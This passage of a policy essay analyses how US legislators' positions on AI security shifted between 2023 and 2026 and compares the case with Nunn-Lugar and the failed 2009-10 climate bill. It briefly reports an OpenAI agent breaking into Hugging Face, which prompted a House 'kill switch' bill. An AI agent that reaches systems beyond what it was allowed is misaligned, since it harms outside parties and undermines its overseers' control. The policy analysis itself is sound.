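Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican, attacked Biden's order in a March 2024 newspaper article, comparing it unfavourably with the light regulation of the early internet. In 2025 he led the Senate push to suspend state AI laws and proposed letting AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. By September 2026 he was negotiating a bill that would reportedly impose a duty of care on frontier developers and let the government block some releases. He still wanted a single national rule with limits on regulators, as his objection to Mark Warner's AI Safety Board showed. But he was now prepared to consider new federal duties as part of the deal, a change that came more than a year and a half after Trump's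 return.

Vice President J.D. Vance has changed his wording more than his position. As a senator from Ohio in July 2024, he told a Commerce Committee hearing that large companies' warnings about AI dangers might lead Congress to write rules that protected those companies from competitors. In February 2025 he opened a speech in Paris with "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". When the companies signed their accord in September 2026, he praised the administration's preference for working with them over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). He was now defending a document about safety controls, but he opposed binding rules on all three occasions.

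Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican, wanted compulsory federal oversight under both presidents, although he could easily have dropped the issue when his own party took the White House. In 2023 he and Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing body, and in 2025 they proposed a milder measure, a testing programme in the Energy Department. They made that change before Mythos and the July 2026 incidents, so it was probably an attempt to win votes.

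Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, has changed his emphasis, but it is less clear whether his policy has changed. In June 2023, as majority leader, he said that innovation must be the "North Star" of AI policy. In March 2024 he announced up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, and that May he defended a roadmap that had no binding rules for frontier models. Two days after the 2026 elections, he named protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres as one of his priorities for the new Congress, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). His support for that popular cause does not show whether he now wants the government to be able to stop the release of a model.

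Cantwell still supports federal testing of AI models but now favors stronger measures. Her 2024 bill would have given a voluntary testing institute a legal basis. By September 2026, she wanted the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the principles she published a month later, which also relied on federal testing.

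Warner changed his position fastest. In May 2024 he and the Republican Thom Tillis proposed a voluntary database of AI security incidents. His July 2026 bill also left incident reporting voluntary. Within about ten weeks, by September, he wanted to compel companies to report incidents and to share models with a new board before releasing them. His aim of finding security failures early did not change.

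### Loyalty, evidence or public opinion

Loyalty to the president does not explain all of these Republicans' positions. Hawley did not move when Trump did, and Cruz was negotiating a binding law while Trump was saying that AI needed no guardrail beyond a strong president. Speaker Mike Johnson's position is more consistent with loyalty, because he matched Trump's opposition to regulation in September 2026. But Johnson may simply agree with Trump, since the House task force he helped appoint in 2024, under Biden, was also reluctant to restrict developers. Loyalty can be distinguished from agreement only when the president changes his mind and a legislator has to choose whether to follow.

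The withdrawal of Anthropic's models came close to such a test for Democrats. A federal department had blocked the use of a frontier model on security grounds, which many Democrats thought the government should be able to do. On August 3 five Democratic senators, including Warner and Adam Schiff, wrote to the administration to complain about how it had acted. They argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that one blacklisted Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the directive (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). Republicans had made a similar argument about competitiveness against Biden.

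Party rivalry probably made the senators more willing to oppose Trump, but they still supported oversight. They asked for a law with public standards, a chance for companies to answer the evidence against them, and clear criteria for lifting restrictions. Schiff's later MONITOR Act would require government approval of every advanced model, which would give the federal government more power than Trump's officials had claimed, but under rules written by Congress.

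New evidence is the best explanation for the timing of the administration's shift. NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* says that concerns about Mythos triggered the June order. The order's focus on cyberattacks fits that account, as does Warner's move to compulsory reporting after the Hugging Face breach. But people drew different conclusions from the evidence. Trump knew about Mythos when he delayed the order, and after the July incidents he called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. People who already distrusted regulation responded with voluntary tests, while those who already favoured it asked for stricter laws. Events changed beliefs about means much more than beliefs about the proper role of government, roughly as Sabatier expected.

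Public opinion explains less about the timing, because voters had favoured regulation for years. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI and 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. The word "guardrails" could cover anything from a warning label to a ban, so the 91 per cent did not endorse any particular bill. Strong public feeling also did not make Congress act before the election. In the last week of September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only plausible one.

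Voters may still have influenced what politicians chose to talk about. Trump held his signing ceremony five weeks before the election, and Schumer's attention to electricity bills matches voters' anger about data centres. Warner is hard to classify because he toughened his bill after the July incidents, while he was running for re-election on AI. Both the incidents and the campaign gave him reason to do so, and his record doesn't show which mattered more.

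Staff changes also help explain why the administration reversed itself. In June 2026 Axios reported that David Sacks had stepped back from daily work and that Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave. Both came from Silicon Valley and had shaped the early policy of light regulation. Lutnick, who signed the letter to Anthropic, was among those gaining influence. According to Just Security, his department announced the withdrawal of Biden's diffusion rule in May 2025 because it "would have stifled American innovation". The department used the same kind of power against an American company thirteen months later.

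### Which former officials kept their influence

Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's first director, left in February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit where Vance spoke. The American delegation did not include the institute's staff. Kelly later joined Anthropic, as did Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council. Buchanan became an outside adviser to the company. Conrad Stosz, who had led policy work at the institute, moved to Transluce, a non-profit that develops tools for examining AI systems.

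These moves kept experienced people in the field but took them out of government just before it needed them. Anthropic gained people who understood how agencies assess dangerous technology, but hiring them also left the company exposed, because several had served a president whom Trump's officials despised. There is no proof that this led to the June directive, and Trump's officials already had a separate quarrel with Anthropic over military use of its models.

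CAISI kept its agreements with developers but lost influence within the government. Trump did not name it in the June order, which gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the head of NIST, and let the NSA decide which models mattered. The NSA has far more money and cyber expertise, so it was a defensible choice for a test of hacking ability. But the NSA works in secret, so outside researchers and smaller companies have a harder time finding out what standard a model has to meet. The five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain what each agency, including CAISI, was responsible for.

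Republicans who left government did not automatically keep their influence either. Ball had helped write the 2025 Action Plan, but by June 2026 he was outside the administration and could only criticise the Anthropic directive in public. Michael Kratsios, by contrast, was a White House technology official in Trump's first term, worked for the AI data company Scale AI while Biden was president, and returned in 2025 to run the White House science office. A specialist's influence can therefore survive a period in opposition if the same party returns to power and still wants that person.

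### What the November 2026 elections changed

Democrats won at least 258 seats in the House, their largest majority since 1992, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). From January 3, 2027, their leaders will choose which bills reach the floor. If every member votes, they can pass an AI bill without Republican votes even if 40 Democrats oppose it. They would need 32 Republicans to override a veto.

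In January, Democratic committee chairs in the House will also be able to subpoena evidence. In October, Zoe Lofgren of California and other senior committee Democrats wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX, asking them to describe their security practices and report cases in which AI tools had done things their designers did not intend. The companies were free to ignore the letter because Democrats were in the minority. Lofgren is seeking to chair the Science Committee, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants AI executives to testify under oath, Claims Journal reports. Unlike caucus briefings, hearings could give Congress its first detailed record of how models behave inside the companies.

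The Democrats' 56-44 majority in the Senate will give them control of the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chairs. Cantwell is next in line to replace him. Cruz will no longer be able to decide whether the committee votes on an AI bill, but he and other Republicans will still be able to hold up a bill if the filibuster survives. Democrats will also gain power over appointments, since senators confirm nominees by simple majority. They could, for example, refuse to confirm a new head of the Bureau of Industry and Security until the Commerce Department explained how it decides to restrict a model.

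AI became an issue in the contest to lead the new Senate majority. On November 19 John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, asking for a "day-one plan". He proposed a select committee on AI, support for outside evaluators and possibly a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen replied with a plan for compulsory independent evaluations, liability for developers and a bipartisan joint committee with the House (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Democrats re-elected Schumer on December 1 (Gunn, 2026, *Senate Democrats select Schumer as majority leader, defeating challenger Van Hollen*). The vote is little evidence of what senators thought of the two men's AI policies, because they choose a leader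 for many other reasons.

Hickenlooper also told his colleagues that a select committee could help make Democrats "the party Americans trust" on AI. That may be good electoral advice, but it gives Republicans a reason to avoid bills from such a committee, and Democrats will need Republican votes to pass them. In the Reuters report that Claims Journal republished, Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, said that Democrats could try to put AI rules into bills that Congress must pass every year, and that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

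## What makes a coalition last, and how that is measured

A coalition can be stable in four senses. The same people may stay in it, they may keep the same position, the organisation they set up may survive, or the laws and programmes they won may remain in force. Coalitions on AI security have often been stable in some of these senses but not others. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have been partners since 2023, but they gave up their licensing proposal for a milder testing programme and have passed neither. Laws based on NSCAI's advice remained in force after it closed in 2021. The AI Safety Institute continued its testing work through a change of president, though under a new name.

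Each kind of stability needs its own evidence:

| What lasts | What to record | A simple measure |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Dated lists of sponsors, caucus members and signatories | Share of the original members still in office who take part two years later |
| Position | Bill texts, votes and public statements | Share of members who give the same answer to a fixed question before and after a change of president |
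| Organisation | Staff, budget, funders and legal status | Whether it still does its original job, and how long its money will last |
| Results | Laws, rules, budgets and staffing | Share of adopted measures still working, checked every year |

A fair measure of whether members stay in a coalition leaves out those who lose or give up their seats. Ken Buck stopped sponsoring AI bills because he left Congress, not because he changed his mind. To measure whether members keep their positions, a researcher has to choose a question, such as whether the federal government should be able to stop the release of a model, before looking at the answers. Otherwise it is too easy to call any reversal a new emphasis.

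Some of the data already exist in Dobson and Lollis (2026), which scores members of both chambers from 1983 to the Congress that ended in January 2025. According to the Center for Effective Lawmaking, which published the working paper, the scores count both the support a member's bills attract from the other party and the support the member gives to the other party's bills, broken down by policy area. AI security bills fall under several areas, including defence, trade and science, so someone would have to pick them out individually. The scores also don't cover Trump's second term.

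How long a result lasts depends partly on its legal form. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved Jay Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A commerce secretary can close the centre or change its job unless such a law is passed. If the bill became law, only Congress could abolish the centre, although an administration could still leave it short of staff.

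### The party balance of a caucus

The cross-party share is twice the smaller party's membership divided by the total, so an even split scores 1 and a one-party group scores 0. Smalley counted seven Republicans among the 26 founding members of the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. If the other 19 are Democrats, the share is 14/26, or 0.54. Because the group is so small, losing just one Republican would lower the share to 12/25, or 0.48.

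The share does not measure influence, because it gives a committee chair who can schedule a vote the same weight as a first-term member who cannot. It also does not measure commitment, because members risk very little by joining the caucus. George Whitesides, one of its chairs, has said it will look for "targeted" solutions that do not imperil innovation, and a member can support that goal without accepting any particular duty on developers. Acts that carry political risk are better evidence of commitment. Brian Mast, for example, kept pushing his chip bill while Nvidia and the president's AI adviser opposed it.

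### Small groups, repeated partners

In *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress*, Pereira, Preti and colleagues (2026) treated the sponsor and cosponsors of each House and Senate bill from 1973 to January 2025 as a group. They compared the number of Democrats among the cosponsors with the number expected if the cosponsors had been drawn at random from the chamber. Their score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the mix matches chance.

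For House bills with Democratic sponsors, the score was 0.13 in groups of two to four members, 0.84 in groups of 41 to 72, and 0.48 in the largest groups. Republican sponsors' bills leaned the other way, again with the strongest sorting in middle-sized groups. Part of the difference comes from how the score is calculated, since the smallest Democratic-led groups could not have scored above 0.58. But the share of cosponsors from the other party shows a similar pattern. As Congress polarised, that share fell substantially in middle-sized groups but held steady in small ones.

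Two-member partnerships like Hawley and Blumenthal's have therefore survived polarisation best. Growing from a pair to a few dozen members is harder. The new House caucus is about that size, and more than a quarter of its members are Republicans. That is encouraging for its founders, though joining a caucus is a weaker commitment than endorsing a bill.

Pereira and colleagues also studied how groups grow, using about 1.46 million cases in which a House member joined an existing bill. They compared each new cosponsor with ten colleagues who had not joined. Past work with the people already on the bill was a better predictor of who would join than past work with its sponsor alone. One in ten House bills with 51 sponsors had exactly the same list of sponsors as another bill. When the researchers shuffled the data, almost no groups of more than three members repeated.

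So it is not unusual for a small circle of House Republicans to sponsor one AI security bill after another. The finding also suggests a sponsor might gain more by recruiting someone with many past partners than by writing to every office. However, the researchers could not observe shared committees or caucuses, which may explain both the earlier partnerships and the new ones.

### Do bipartisan sponsors pass more bills?

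In *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking*, Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman (2022) studied members of both chambers of Congress from 1973 to 2016. They scored each member on how far their bills advanced, with an average score of 1, and compared each legislator's scores across Congresses, controlling for seniority, committee posts and similar advantages. When the share of cosponsors from the other party rose by about 19 percentage points, the member's score was 0.08 higher in the House and 0.06 higher in the Senate. The benefit peaked when cosponsors were split about evenly between the parties.

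That is a modest gain compared with chairing a House committee, which was associated with a score 2.77 points higher, more than 30 times as much. The scores cover legislators' overall records, so they don't show that having sponsors from both parties makes a particular AI bill 6 or 8 per cent likelier to pass. Members may seek partners in the other party mainly for bills that were already easy to pass.

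The benefit is larger for members of the majority. Going from no cosponsors of the other party to half was associated with an estimated gain of about 0.56 points for House members in the majority and 0.14 for those in the minority. Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Whitesides will move into the majority in January 2027, so Republican partners may become more useful to them even though they will need those partners less to win a House vote.

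Republicans differ in their reasons to co-operate. Vanderbilt University's *Quantifying the power of bipartisan coalitions* (2023) quotes Harbridge-Yong saying that conservatives who want smaller government can benefit from inaction. A member who wants no AI regulation gets that result when every bill dies. Inexperience may be another obstacle. Dobson and Lollis cite research linking political amateurs to less collaboration between the parties, and the 2026 elections will bring many new members into the House.

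### Why most laws are bipartisan and most bipartisan bills fail

Curry and Lee, in *Non-Party Government* (2019), examined votes on laws enacted from 1973 to 2016. On average, 66 per cent of the House minority party voted for landmark laws. Most minority-party members voted against the law in 32 per cent of these cases in the House and 19 per cent in the Senate. Stronger party discipline had not made laws noticeably more partisan, except in the Congress of 2009–10, when Democrats had large majorities in both chambers.

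These figures cover only measures that became law. If Congress passed 20 bills, including 18 of the 300 that had support from both parties, nine in ten new laws would be bipartisan, but only 6 per cent of the bipartisan bills would have passed. The 14 AI bills that the House task force endorsed had support from both parties, and none became law in that Congress.

*Unified or divided government?* (Curry and Lee, 2020) followed 265 goals that majority parties in Congress set between 1985 and 2018. Parties failed completely on 43 per cent of them when they also held the presidency and on 49 per cent when control was divided. Under divided government, 60 per cent of the successes came after the majority had dropped its more controversial demands. If Democrats follow that pattern in 2027, they might get Trump to accept audits and incident reports by dropping a demand for the power to block a model,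 though he could still refuse both.

### Did the parties' views on regulation move closer?

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships before and after the launch of ChatGPT. They received 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, and asked both groups whether the government should regulate AI.

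| Support for regulating AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Gap | 32 points | 16 points |

The gap halved mainly because Republican support rose by 25 points. If both waves were simple random samples, the 16-point narrowing would have a margin of error of about 11 points. The parties therefore probably moved closer, but possibly by much less than the table shows.

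The two survey waves had different respondents, so they can show that opinion among local officials changed, but not that individual Republicans changed their minds and kept their new view. The second wave also ended before Biden's October 2023 executive order and Trump's campaign against it. A better test of whether positions last would be to survey the same officials again after each change of president.

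The two parties also differed more over policy than over the effects they expected AI to have, much as they do in Congress.

### Testing the theories

Paul Sabatier expected coalitions to keep much the same members for a decade or more. It is too early to test this in frontier model policy, because the models became a major political issue only in 2023. The alliance against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws split within a year, when a federal proposal appeared. But it may never have been a coalition as Sabatier defined the term, since its members agreed only on opposing the moratorium.

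Sabatier also expected people to give up secondary beliefs about means before beliefs about the field as a whole. Hawley and Blumenthal's move from licensing to testing fits this expectation, as does Mark Warner's move from voluntary to compulsory reporting. State law fits less well. He counted the division of authority between levels of government as a policy core belief, which should change slowly, yet in June 2026 Lori Trahan proposed overriding state laws on AI development, and by December she had dropped the idea. Perhaps she never changed her mind and only stopped offering Republicans a concession. Bills reflect bargains as well as beliefs, so they are poor evidence for a theory about beliefs unless a researcher also interviews the sponsors.

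Events outside a policy field are thought to be necessary for major change within it, but not sufficient. Two days after OpenAI admitted that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The breach brought the bill's supporters attention, but they still lacked the votes to pass it, and it had not become law by early December.

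The hardest case for Sabatier's original framework to explain is the Trump administration's turn in spring 2026 towards testing and then compulsion. No election had intervened, and the main trigger, Anthropic's Mythos model, came from within the AI field. Later versions of the framework allow policy change to come from shocks inside a field and from negotiated agreements. They fit the record better, but they allow so many causes that it is hard to imagine a policy change that would count against them.

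Peter Haas's theory fits AI security less well. He expected a community of experts to gain influence over an unfamiliar technical problem when its members shared beliefs about the problem's causes. Officials turned to experts after ChatGPT appeared, but in *Helen Toner and Zach Arnold on a Common Agenda* (Frazier, Toner and colleagues, 2024), Toner recalled that policymakers who called five people might get "five different answers". AI security had many experts in 2023, but they did not form the kind of community Haas described.

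### Catastrophic risks and present harms

Some of that disagreement was between people worried about future catastrophe and people worried about harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and surveillance. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024), who both worked at Georgetown's CSET, called the two groups "doomers" and "ethicists" and argued that their quarrel was helping technology lobbyists.

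Many ethicists saw talk of extinction as hype, or as a trick by companies to distract from the damage their products were doing, while many doomers thought present harms were trivial compared with the disasters they feared. The suspicion of motives resembles the "devil shift" that Weible and Nohrstedt describe, but here it divided people who all wanted regulation.

Arnold and Toner proposed policies that each camp could support for its own reasons:

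- more AI expertise and better pay in government;
- research on how to measure what models can do and how they fail;
- independent audits, with a public body to oversee the auditors, as in company accounting;
- a public system for tracking AI incidents, with powers to investigate;
- disclosure of training data, test results and risk management by developers of high-stakes systems;
- clear rules on who is liable when a system causes harm.

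People with different concerns about AI could work together on measurement. A regulator worried about biased hiring software and one worried about bioweapons both need tests that other people can repeat. In an interview with Frazier and colleagues, Toner said campaigners should also stop rejecting a bill that solves one problem just because it leaves others unsolved.

One good objection is that a shared method still leaves the camps competing for the same budget, because tests for racial bias need different data and specialists from tests of whether a model will help with pathogens. Another is that the list leaves out the most divisive questions in Congress, who can stop a release and whether states can go further.

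The biggest weakness is that uniting these camps does not necessarily unite the parties. The paper acknowledges that many of the ethicists' concerns echo those of the contemporary left. Adding tests for racial bias to a testing bill might please civil rights groups but lose the votes of Republicans who would have supported tests on cyberattacks. The September 2026 letter to the Senate is evidence for both sides of the argument, since it united consumer and AI safety groups but attracted few conservatives.

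### The programme to secure Soviet weapons

In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow raised fears about who would control nearly 30,000 Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up. Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and his House counterpart, Les Aspin, proposed letting the president spend up to $1 billion from the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union. The United States was coming out of a recession, and members of both parties disliked foreign aid. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the plan in November.

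Nunn then joined Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican and former chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. They cut the sum to $400 million and limited it mainly to securing and destroying weapons. Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist who had led a study of the danger, briefed senators. On November 25 the Senate approved the revised plan 86 to 8, and President George H.W. Bush signed it in December.

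Several features helped the programme last. The Pentagon ran it, and Congress renewed its funding in the annual defence bills. American contractors did much of the work, so spending abroad also supported companies at home. Lugar could report results that anyone could understand, such as the numbers of warheads taken out of service and submarines cut up. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent their nuclear warheads to Russia, although diplomacy and security assurances also played a large part.

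The programme could also lose its less popular parts without collapsing. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they stopped the programme from paying for Russian officers' housing and the conversion of arms factories, but kept money for dismantling weapons. Congress later withheld funds for two years from a Russian plant for destroying chemical weapons, then restored the funding.

Nunn left the Senate in 1997 and Lugar in 2013, and the programme survived both departures. Russia let the original agreement expire in 2013 and ended most of the remaining work on nuclear security at the end of 2014, but the Pentagon still runs projects in other countries. In terms of the four kinds of stability, the original members left, Congress kept its basic position, the organisation survived, and many results, such as the dismantling of submarines, were permanent.

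### The climate bill that never reached a vote

In June 2009 the House passed a climate bill by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour. It would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and required companies to hold tradable permits. That autumn three senators began working on their own version: John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat; Joe Lieberman, a Connecticut independent who sat with the Democrats; and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican.

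The senators planned to win over Republicans by combining limits on emissions with more offshore drilling and support for nuclear power. But in March 2010 the Obama administration announced it would open new areas to drilling, before the senators could trade that concession for votes. Graham was already under attack in his home state, where one county's Republican party had formally censured him. He withdrew in late April, two days before the bill's planned launch, complaining that the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, intended to take up immigration first.

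The Deepwater Horizon oil rig had exploded in the Gulf of Mexico a few days earlier. The spill made drilling unacceptable to many Democrats, and drilling was a large part of what the bill offered Republicans. Kerry and Lieberman published the bill without Graham in May. Reid gave up on it in July without bringing it to a vote.

Democrats held 59 seats for most of 2010, one short of the number needed to end debate. Keeping Graham would still not have been enough, because several Democrats from coal and manufacturing states feared higher energy prices. Curry and Lee list the climate effort among failures caused by disagreement inside the majority party. The three negotiators' partnership lasted about six months, though their cross-party share, counting Lieberman as a Democrat, was 0.67, higher than the House AI caucus has now.

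### How far the comparisons apply to AI

Nunn and Lugar asked Congress to fund work that the Soviet successor states mostly wanted done, and no American industry had to accept new limits. Their example is a fair guide to proposals for more CAISI staff or better tests, which also cost public money and don't restrict companies. It applies poorly to a law that would let officials keep a company's product off the market, since the company can lobby, sue and finance the next election campaign.

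AI policy also has no equivalent of the warhead count. An official can report how many models CAISI has tested, but not how many catastrophes the tests prevented. And once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can recall every copy, so governments can't permanently eliminate the model as they can a missile.

The climate bill resembles AI legislation more closely in its politics. Both the House bill and the Kerry–Lieberman version would have stopped states from running their own emissions markets, at least for a time, so negotiators faced a similar argument over preemption. They also relied on one politically vulnerable Republican. But a cap on emissions would have raised costs for households and whole industries, while most frontier AI bills would put duties on a few very rich companies. A senator from West Virginia had thousands of coal miners to protect in 2010, and few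 senators have a comparable constituency in frontier AI. Data centres may change that where they bring jobs, though voters in many places have been trying to keep them out.
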